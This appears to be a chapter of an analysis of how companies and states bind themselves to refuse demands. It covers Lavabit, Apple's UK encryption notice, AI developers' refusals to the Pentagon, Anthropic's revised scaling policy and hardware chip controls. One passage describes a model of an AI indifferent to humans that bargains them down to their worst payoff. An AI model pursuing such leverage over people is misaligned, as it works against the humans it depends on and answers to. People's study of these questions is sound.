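On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to collect data about one user's messages, though not their contents, and required Lavabit to help. Levison told agents that day that he did not intend to comply. He led them to believe he could decrypt the information but would not, because he did not want to defeat his own system. Lavabit used only five pairs of encryption keys for more than 400,000 users, so giving up one could expose people who had nothing to do with the case. On 1 August a district judge ordered him to hand over the keys by the next afternoon. He supplied an 11-page printout of largely illegible characters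 in 4-point type. On 5 August the court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until he complied. He handed over the keys two days later and only then closed the company.

The penalty worked because Levison could still comply. It also matches one of Schelling's suggestions, a punishment that starts small and grows over time. Levison's refusal was visible, but he had not bound himself before the demand arrived, and he had told the agents he could do what they wanted. According to the ACLU of Virginia's *In Re*, he closed Lavabit because he believed he could no longer call it secure once he had given up the keys.

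The refusal partly succeeded as denial, because the government permanently lost six weeks of data about its target. But leaving after an order has arrived may count as disobedience. Techdirt's *Feds Threaten To Arrest Lavabit Founder For Shutting Down His Service* quotes an NBC News report that a prosecutor emailed Levison's lawyer on the day of the closure to say that Levison may have "violated the court order". The appeals court upheld the contempt sanctions in April 2014.

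Silent Circle, another company with an encrypted email service, satisfied the argument's conditions much better. According to Reason's *Feds Threaten To Arrest Email Provider for Closing Rather Than Snooping*, the company closed its service almost immediately after Lavabit closed its own, and deleted its users' stored data so that no similar order could reach the data. It acted publicly, before any demand, and could not restore what it had deleted. But the company gave up a product to avoid an order that might never have come, and its customers lost their mail without warning.

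Few companies could follow either example. In *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) observed that Levison could close Lavabit because he did not answer to public shareholders. Schneier wrote that the heads of Facebook or Google would lose their jobs if they shut down their companies to avoid secret demands for data.

### Apple's encrypted backups in the United Kingdom

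Apple has tried to combine a partial exit with making itself unable to comply with demands for data. Its Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts iCloud backups, photos and other files with keys held only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the files or give their contents to investigators.

In January 2025 Britain's Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that the notice covered encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. The next month Apple stopped offering this encryption to new users in the UK. It said that ten categories of their data would revert to standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys, but that iMessage and FaceTime would remain end-to-end encrypted. It repeated that it had never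 built a back door into its products and never would. Apple can't turn the encryption off remotely, so it said that existing users would have to do so themselves to keep their accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new British users still could not turn it on as of 21 November 2026, and Apple had reportedly set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

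By withdrawing the feature, Apple gave the British government much of what it wanted at home, even though the withdrawal looks like a refusal to build a back door. Investigators with legal authority can again ask Apple for the backups of users who would otherwise have chosen the stronger encryption. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied". Apple still refused the demand for access to data worldwide.

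The British government reportedly dropped that demand, but American pressure explains this better than Apple's commitment does. Three judges of Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), recount the reports. In July 2025, British officials told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office would have to back down because the US vice president was angry. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* then reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, and quoted British sources saying Washington was no longer pressing Britain to rescind it. Computer Weekly describes the new order as limited to British users.

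This second notice came after Apple had withdrawn the feature from new British users. Because its content is secret, outsiders can't tell what more it requires. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge in October 2025 after a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, but the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

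Apple's inability to read the files was visible and real, but Apple could reverse it for the future by withdrawing the feature. The British government used a power that covers a company's ability to comply, not just a particular set of files. It also had a reason to care about other companies, because if one could escape a lawful power by redesigning its product, the others could too, and the power would soon be worth little. Its spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a suspect's home, parcels or car, and that the online world should be no different. Apple had helped the police lawfully for years, and the notice only required it to remain able to do so. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, not the boardrooms of technology companies.

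Secrecy also weakened Apple's position. Schelling wrote that a party can stake its reputation on a refusal only if the public can see both the demand and the outcome, and that the other side may therefore try to keep them secret. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the attorney general and the vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Apple had promised many times before never to build a back door, and it could still rely on that promise.

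### Destroying Taiwan's chip plants

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and according to the paper, domestic factories made only 6% of the chips used in China in 2020. The aim was to convince China's leaders that conquest would leave them worse off than the existing peace, without relying on an American threat to fight.

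The plants would stay in use until an invasion began, so Taiwan could still decide not to destroy them. By then the threat would have failed to deter China, and a Taiwanese government that hoped to survive the war would have good reason to keep its most valuable industry. China could expect it to do so. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed. This would make the threat easier to believe, but a false alarm could destroy the plants in peacetime. Closing them in advance would remove any doubt, but Taiwan would lose the industry it wants to protect.

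The proposal also assumes that China wants the plants, or at least needs their chips, enough to give up the island. China's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that reunification was "definitely not for TSMC". This is weak evidence, since Beijing would have reason to deny an interest in the plants whether or not it had one. Gatestone Institute's *Destroying Taiwan*, a hostile reply from an American advocacy organisation, similarly claims that China's leader would take the island even in ruins. If China mainly wants the territory, it could still achieve its goal after the plants were destroyed. It would lose more by conquering the island, and Taiwan would have to hope that the loss was enough to deter it.

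The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that the plan to destroy Taiwan's chip plants could hurt Taiwan more than China. Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and the plants give other countries a reason to care what happens to Taiwan. McKinney and Harris had warned that refusing even to consider economic self-harm would signal an unwillingness to take risks in self-defence. The article replies that self-harm alone does not make a signal effective, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead. An embargo would leave the plants standing, and the governments imposing it could offer to lift it if China withdrew. But they could also lift it if China stayed, so an embargo would bind them less than destroying the plants would.

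### What an AI developer could bind itself to

AI developers can make themselves unable to meet some demands. A company that keeps no record of its customers' conversations can't hand over past ones, although a state could order it to start keeping them. But a developer can meet a demand for a custom model as long as it has the weights and engineers who can adapt them. Most of the commitments it can make are therefore refusals, and their strength depends on who can reverse them.

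The simplest such commitment is a policy of declining a class of contracts, such as work on weapons. A company's board can usually change such a policy at its next meeting, and investors can press it to do so. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out work on weapons, but the company removed that commitment in February 2025. Schelling thought commitments hold better when they rest on a principle, because giving way in one case then discredits the principle in others. But he also noted that an opponent can make retreat easier by offering an interpretation in which the party has kept its word. A promise to avoid "harmful" military work is easier to reinterpret this way than a promise to build nothing that selects targets without human approval.

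If the refusal is written into the company's charter, the board can't reverse it alone. Under Delaware law, where many American companies incorporate, the board has to propose a charter amendment and the shareholders generally have to approve it. The charter can also require a larger majority or the consent of an outside body. Investors may still be able to override such arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, was designed to choose most of the company's directors, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

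Like the instructions to Schelling's agent, a charter term may still hold long enough to settle a particular dispute. If a government gives a developer three days to accept a demand and a shareholder vote takes two months, its management can't comply in time without breaching the charter. A patient government can wait for the vote. The developer's home state can also pass a law that overrides the charter, and may already have legal powers to force a company to supply it.

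A company can leave a foreign market without anyone else's agreement, but its board can later decide to return. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. By 2018 its engineers were working on a censored search app for China, which the company abandoned after protests from employees and others. The commitment to stay out is stronger if leaving means selling local data centres or giving up licences that would take years to regain. A company's home state can forbid it to sell its products abroad but generally can't order it to do so.

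A home state has more power to obstruct relocation than any other option. A developer can copy model weights to another country in hours, but it can't move its data centres or staff so easily. The home state can require an export licence for the weights or for the chips the company would need abroad. It can also restrict the work of its own citizens, as the United States has done since 2022 for some work at Chinese chip plants. Investors can block the move if it needs their approval, and employees can decline to go. A board that relocates can bring the company back, but this is less likely than a change of policy because moving twice is expensive.

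A move during a dispute may also look like evasion, as Lavabit's closure did to the prosecutor. Even if the move succeeds, the new host has authority over the company and can make its own demands. The old home state keeps its leverage if the company still wants to sell there. If 45 of the 60 that the developer stood to lose came from sales in its home country, those 45 would still be at risk after it moved its headquarters abroad. The developer would still do better to comply and lose 40.

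## What is a refusal worth when rivals will supply?

A developer that has bound itself to refuse may escape pressure but still have no leverage. Its leverage depends on how much the other side loses from the refusal, and a state that can buy a similar model elsewhere loses little.

Suppose the best model would be worth 100 a year to a state after paying for it, and the second-best 85. Switching suppliers costs 10. If the developer of the best model refuses to supply it, the state buys the second-best and gets 75 in the first year, a loss of 25. The other 75 gives the developer no leverage, because a rival can supply it. In later years the loss falls to 15, since the state has to switch only once.

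Now suppose every frontier developer (a company whose models are among the most capable) refuses. The state can still use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. If that model is worth 60, the state ends up with 50 after switching, so the joint refusal leaves it 50 worse off.

Refusal by some developers may achieve little more than refusal by one. If there are three frontier developers and the third has a model worth 80, the state's losses are as follows.

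| Developers that refuse | Best model still available | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| The best | 85 | 25 |
| The best and the second-best | 80 | 30 |
| All three | 60 (open-weight) | 50 |

The second developer's refusal adds only 5 to the state's loss, while the third's adds 20, so most of the extra leverage depends on the last developer to join.

### Why each developer gains by accepting

A developer gains most from selling to the state when all the others refuse. If all three developers are refusing, the state would pay the second-best up to 25 above its usual price, because that is what the state would save by buying from it. Suppose they split the saving equally, so the developer gets 12.5. If the third developer were also willing to sell, the second-best could charge only 5 more than the third, the difference in value between their models.

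The developer may also lose something by accepting, say 5 from resignations and damaged standing. It still gains 7.5 overall, so a developer that cares only about its own income accepts. Another developer might think the state's intended use is very harmful, and count it as a loss of 10 if any frontier model serves that use. If every rival refuses, accepting would leave this developer 2.5 worse off, so it refuses too. But if it expects a rival to accept, it will suffer the loss of 10 whatever it does, so it would accept a contract worth only 6.

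A joint refusal can last if the developers care enough about the outcome and each expects the others to keep refusing. It can end if one developer doesn't care, or if a rumour spreads that one is about to agree to supply.

### Dependence without a chokepoint

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a more extreme result, that leverage requires a chokepoint. The paper models bargaining between humans and AI, and asks whether AI systems' need for things that humans supply would be enough to keep humans better off than they were before AI. In the relevant part of the model, an AI that does not care about humans depends on an input that two or more identical groups of humans can each supply. Each group names the payoff it requires. The AI buys from a group that asks least, and the others get their disagreement payoff, which Mohseni assumes is lower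 than what they had before AI.

Under the proposition, every group, including the one that makes the sale, ends up with only its disagreement payoff. Suppose that payoff is 20 and the winning group asks for 30. A losing group could ask for 29, win the sale and gain 9. The same is true of any price above 20, so the bidding stops only at 20. The result holds however much the AI depends on the input, because the AI's need does not affect what one seller must ask to undercut another. Mohseni notes an exception for a coalition of suppliers that jointly controls the input.

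The proof does not require human sellers or an AI buyer, so it would also apply to a state buying from developers if its other assumptions held, but they hold only roughly. Frontier models are not identical, and the developer of the best one can charge for its advantage, which is worth 25 in the example once the state has settled in with it. The proof also assumes that one seller can meet all of the buyer's demand. If rivals were short of compute and could each serve only part of a ministry's demand, the ministry would have to deal with several of them and would be less able to play them off against one another.

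The groups in the model also compete over how much they are paid, whereas a developer that objects to a use at any price drops out of the bidding. If two similar developers remain, they can still undercut each other, but if only one remains, the others' refusals have made it a chokepoint, and it can demand better terms than before.

### The Pentagon's other suppliers

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" and threatened to punish the company. The value of Anthropic's refusal then depended heavily on whether its rivals would accept the Pentagon's standard.

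Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to stand with Anthropic. It argued that the scarcity of frontier models gives developers leverage only if they use it together, and that nobody would believe their other safety commitments if they gave in as soon as a powerful customer asked. It also objected that "lawful" is a weak limit, because laws change, some interpretations are classified, and a company can't audit what happens in secret systems. It warned that companies that enable serious harm may be blamed for years, as Facebook was over Myanmar.

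The government's case against a joint refusal is stronger than its case against a single one. If one developer declines a contract, the military can buy elsewhere, but if all of them decline together, a few private companies can stop an elected government's lawful policy. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported the Pentagon's view that such decisions belong to the military and that officials could not argue over individual uses with a supplier before or after the fact. One source doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the military's operations to know how they used Claude, although another said Anthropic could.

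Anthropic was hard to replace at first. On 19 February, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, and a senior official told Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. OpenAI, Google and xAI already supplied models for unclassified work and had lifted their ordinary safeguards for it. All three were also negotiating over classified work, and a source acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. The Pentagon therefore had something to gain from being tough even if Anthropic never gave in.

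xAI broke ranks first. A source told Axios that it had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and Just Security cited reports that it signed an agreement in the last week of February to allow its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions.

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the night of 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract language it published let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and that its models would run only in the cloud with its own safeguards. After criticism that these limits mostly restated existing law, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the department to offer the same terms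 to every developer. On OpenAI's account, it had protected much the same limits by negotiating, but Just Security objected that limits tied to current law can weaken if the law does.

Google reportedly signed an agreement in April that allows use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly advises against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

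Employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this. In late February several hundred of them signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing without human oversight. The letter argued that the government was using each company's fear that the other would give in. In April more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work.

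Such letters can give a company a reason not to accept, since skilled engineers are hard to replace. In 2018, employee protests led Google to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. But other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, so the military lost only the advantage Google had over them. In 2026 both companies signed despite the letters.

### The law on joint refusals

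US competition law might prevent developers from agreeing to refuse together. It forbids many agreements among competitors not to deal with a customer, and it has no general exception for government customers. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who regularly defended poor people at public expense, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even if the lawyers' clients had benefited from it.

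Developers that refused to support surveillance would have a better argument, because they would not be asking for more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. The organisers wanted racial equality and did not compete with the merchants. But in 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. It is uncertain how a court would treat an agreement among AI developers over permitted uses, and the government they refused would decide whether to prosecute.

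Each developer can still decide on its own to refuse and announce that decision, even in the hope that others will follow, as long as they have no agreement. But it then has to guess what its rivals will do, and the state can exploit this by telling each company that another is about to sign. In February 2026 a senior official told Axios that the administration was confident OpenAI and Google would both accept "all lawful use". Sources familiar with those talks said it was not nearly so clear.

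A government can avoid the legal problem by writing the limits into law. If Congress banned a use, no developer could win a contract by permitting it. But this requires the state to restrict itself, and it does not help a developer whose government wants to use AI in that way.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer faces a similar problem when it considers withholding a dangerous model from everyone. If it pauses alone, a company that takes fewer precautions may release a comparable model a few months later.

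Anthropic cited competition from other developers when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this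 situation had not yet arisen. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still promises delays, but only under conditions that depend on competitors' models and precautions. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better precaution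 that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, kept the appendix containing these commitments.

Conditional promises protect a developer from being the only one disadvantaged by restraint. But if every developer promised only to match the others, they could all keep their promises while taking weak precautions, so someone would still have to adopt strong ones first. Developers also need information about their rivals that they may not have, and Anthropic concedes that it will often have to rely on its own judgement. A company under commercial pressure could easily conclude that the evidence about its rivals is insufficient.

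Critics also objected to the change itself. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far Anthropic had broken its promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had explicitly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It accepts that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding pledge.

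If a company warns that it may revise a pledge when rivals don't follow, the pledge is conditional to some extent, and anyone who reads the warning has reason to discount it. But if the company drops the pledge before the situation it feared has arisen, it also gives others a reason to discount its next one. Dropping a pledge is easiest to defend when a lone pause would barely reduce the total risk. How much a pause would reduce it depends on how close the next developer is and how careful that developer would be.

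Anthropic adopted the new policy three days before the Pentagon's deadline, while it was refusing the Pentagon's demand without waiting for its rivals. The two positions are compatible if the refusal had a different purpose from the policy. A developer may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong even when someone else will do it. Such a refusal can achieve its purpose even if it doesn't change what the state does, but it gives the developer no leverage over the state.

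### OpenAI and Cursor

Developers also withhold models from other companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said it would provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

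The cutoff would probably have done Cursor little harm in the short run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI served 5% of the tool's customers. Anthropic, a rival supplier, said it would keep increasing the compute behind Claude in Cursor. Users could also have reached OpenAI's models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists features that would not have worked that way, including autocomplete and background agents. Losing future models might have mattered more, especially if one of them was much better than the alternatives.

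OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had cited in August as a reason for caution. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

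OpenAI's threat may have won it a concession if the new protections are substantial, but it backed down if they are slight. Outsiders can't tell which, because the details are secret. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch about both companies' motives. OpenAI may have wanted revenue before selling shares to the public. SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought, and perhaps to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

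Another possible explanation for the August notice is that OpenAI wanted to keep its option to leave while the two companies negotiated. The contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

### How long a refusal lasts

Even if every frontier developer refuses, open-weight models keep improving. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. The two organizations used different tests, and neither measured how well the models would do a ministry's own work.

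Suppose the state needs only what today's best model can do. In the earlier example, the open-weight model was worth 40 less than the best one over a year, and the state lost another 10 by switching. If open-weight models catch up with today's best after three months, the state loses at most 20 from a joint refusal, 10 from the temporary gap and 10 from switching. If they take eight months, it loses about 37. If they never catch up, it loses 50 in the first year alone.

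Two things could make the refusal's effect last longer. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the Pentagon may be unwilling to use them even on its own computers. The Pentagon may also need to match an adversary that has the newest models, so catching up with today's best would not be enough. If open-weight models continued to lag the newest models by three to eight months, a state restricted to them would stay that far behind, and its loss would continue each year.

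## Does it matter whether the good is physical?

How quickly a refusal takes effect depends on what the customer already has. A ministry that uses a model over a network can lose access in an afternoon, while a ministry that owns chips keeps them after the supplier stops selling. The distinction between physical chips and non-physical model access combines several properties, and a good can have some of them without the others. Four of these properties affect leverage: whether the supplier can withdraw the good after delivery, whether the customer can store it, whether the customer can copy it, and whether it loses value without continued supply.

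| Good | Physical? | Can the supplier withdraw it after delivery? | Can the customer store it? | Can the customer copy it? | Does it lose value without continued supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No, unless they contain a control | Yes | No | Slowly, as chips fail and age |
| Chipmaking machines | Yes | No, but the maker can stop servicing them | Yes | Only with years of engineering | Yes, as parts wear out |
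| Rented compute | No | Yes | No | No | It stops at once |
| Hosted model access | No | Yes | No, only past outputs | No, though outputs can help train an imitation | It stops at once |
| Model weights | No | No | Yes | Yes, almost free | Slowly, as better models appear |
| Updates | No | Usually not once installed | Yes | Often | The installed version works but ages |
| Researchers' work | No | Only future work | Only what they write down | Only what they write down | Unfinished projects slow or stop |

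Hosted access and model weights differ in every property that matters here, although both are non-physical and the same developer may offer both. In most respects, weights are more like chips than like hosted access.

### Stocks and flows

Chips that a country owns are a stock it holds and adds to, while access to a hosted model is a flow that lasts only as long as the supplier keeps providing it.

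Suppose a country has 100 units of chips, buys 50 a year and retires 20. If its supplier cuts it off, it has 80 after one year instead of 130, and 60 after two years instead of 160. The shortfall grows from 38% to 62.5%, and the country runs out only after five years. A customer cut off from a hosted model has nothing on the first day unless it can switch to another.

The chip supplier's losses come sooner than the country's. In the first month, the supplier loses all its income from the country, while the country has only about 4% fewer chips than it would have had. A chip cut-off may therefore create little leverage at first and much more in its second year, provided the supplier can wait that long.

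A chip supplier loses almost nothing by carrying out its threat if other buyers are waiting to take the country's 50 units at nearly the same price. A developer that refuses to license its weights can't make up the lost sale this way, because it could have sold the file to everyone else anyway. Hosted access falls in between, because serving a model uses compute, and a developer that is short of compute can give one customer's share to another.

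A country can also stockpile chips. If it expects a cut-off in a year and doubles that year's order to 100 units, it will have 180 units when the cut-off begins and 140 two years later, which is still more than it has today. A long public warning therefore weakens a supplier's threat to withhold storable goods. A customer can't stockpile hosted access, but it can use the warning to find another supplier.

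### Threats before and after delivery

Once a supplier has delivered chips or weights, it can threaten to withhold only future deliveries. In the earlier example, the ministry accepted a loss of 20 to avoid a 90% chance of losing a service worth 50 to it. If the developer had instead given the ministry the weights, the developer could withhold only new versions. If those were worth 15 to the ministry, it would lose 13.5 on average by defying the developer, which is less than the 20 it would lose by complying, so it would defy. The threat would be as believable as before, but the ministry would have less to lose.

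Irrevocable goods work better as rewards. In the earlier example, the ministry refused to comply when it saw a 60% chance of losing the service anyway. Suppose the developer instead offers the weights in return for compliance, and the ministry would lose 50 by going without them. The ministry complies because the developer cannot take the weights back later. The developer can offer this assurance only once, however, because it then has little left to withhold in the next dispute.

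A supplier can cut a flow in small, reversible steps. A developer could halve a ministry's usage limit for a week and restore it within minutes of an agreement. The ministry would feel the effect at once and see that the threat was real. A chipmaker can delay a month's shipments too, but a country with a large stock of chips may hardly notice.

Because a cut-off is so easy to reverse, it is also less convincing as a commitment. If the developer can restore service in minutes, the ministry may wait for it to do so.

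### Weights, machines and updates

If a developer asks for its weights back and the customer deletes its copy in front of a witness, the developer still can't be sure that no other copy exists. But weights are useless without compute, so if a state holds the weights but rents its chips, its cloud company can still stop it from running the model.

A chipmaking machine has the opposite combination. It weighs many tonnes and its maker can't recall it, but the factory depends on the maker for parts, software and repairs. Suppose that without this support a machine loses a tenth of its remaining output every three months. It would produce 66% of its original output after one year and 43% after two. Its output would fall faster than the country's stock of chips, which fell to 80% and 60%. The factory can slow the decline by hoarding parts, taking them from other machines or training its own engineers.

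American legislators have tried to use this dependence. The MATCH Act, a bill on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, would originally have barred companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines already installed there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that legislators softened the ban to a requirement for US permission. This helps the equipment makers, but it may also suit coercion better. A ban mainly serves denial, since the machines deteriorate whatever China does. If officials decide on each request, they can allow repairs in exchange for a concession and refuse them if China breaks its word.

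Updates matter much as repairs do, although software doesn't wear out. A customer without updates keeps the version it has, and whether this hurts depends on what the customer uses it for. A model that sorts old documents may work just as well next year. One that defends a network against new attacks will fall behind the attackers, and any flaw in its own software will stay unfixed.

Researchers who stop work also leave their employer a stock of finished code and results, but the employer loses their later work and any tacit knowledge that only they have.

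### Controlling chips already abroad

US export law long treated the physical movement of goods as important in its own right. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips might therefore rent the same chips in a third country.

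In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this gap, which it said was meant to bring protections for remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments (BIS 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which were among the most advanced when they came out in 2022.

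The rule can also apply after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts renting this much compute to such a company, it needs a new authorisation, even for chips it has already installed. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

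The United States has claimed the power to withdraw permission for certain uses of chips that have already been delivered. The chip still works if its owner ignores the rule, so the threat relies on fines, prosecution and the loss of future supplies. The threat should work better against an international cloud company that wants more American chips than against a smuggler. The legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently believing it needed one.

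### How a delivered chip could become revocable

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware controls on the AI chip itself. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check what the chip was doing and sign statements about it with a secret key. Optionally, it could also enforce rules, such as blocking very large computations without an unexpired licence.

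The guarantee processor could require a firmware update regularly, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. Petrie and colleagues suggest this to keep security and rules up to date. It would also make the chip less like a stock and more like a flow, because whoever issued the updates could disable the chip by withholding the next one.

In the earlier example, suppose every chip the country buys from now on needs such renewals and its old chips don't. After two years it has 160 units, 100 of them new. If the supplier stops renewing the new ones, they lock and the country is left with its 60 old units, the same number it would have had if the supplier had cut it off two years earlier. The supplier can sell for two years and keep the leverage it would otherwise have lost with each delivery. If renewals are due every three months, the cut-off takes up to three months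 to have its full effect.

A similar design could make model weights harder to pass on. The guarantee processor would encrypt the weights before they left the device, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. A developer could then let a foreign state run a model on the state's own chips without giving the state a file it could copy or alter. If the approved devices also needed licences that expired, the developer could withdraw the model later.

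Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that gives the foreign state irrevocable private access. This would help a developer or state that cared more about reassuring a customer than keeping leverage. They would let different parties set the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree to any change. If several states had to agree, no single state could use a change to threaten the customer, which would strengthen the assurance and weaken the threat.

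The proposal is still a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks need much less new technology. A server sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but to make it appear nearer, the operator would have to extract the secret key and put it in another device.

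In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes using market access to get companies to build in such features. Without a licence, chipmakers could sell each firm in certain less trusted countries only 200 H100-equivalent chips a year, but up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. The features might report a chip's location or slow it down if somebody moved it to a banned country. Burga wrote this as an amendment to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026, but regulators could apply the same principle to other limits.

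The proposal responds to a weakness of ordinary export controls, which don't make a chip less useful once a smuggler has it. Burga acknowledges that an operator could easily take a chip offline to avoid a location check, but doing so would alert officials. He thinks faking locations at scale would be very difficult.

### The Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a US bill that would require regulators to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that he cosponsored, is milder. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

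Supporters argue that the Chip Security Act would let the United States sell more advanced chips abroad. An early text from the House Select Committee on China suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments and simpler approval for more countries. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

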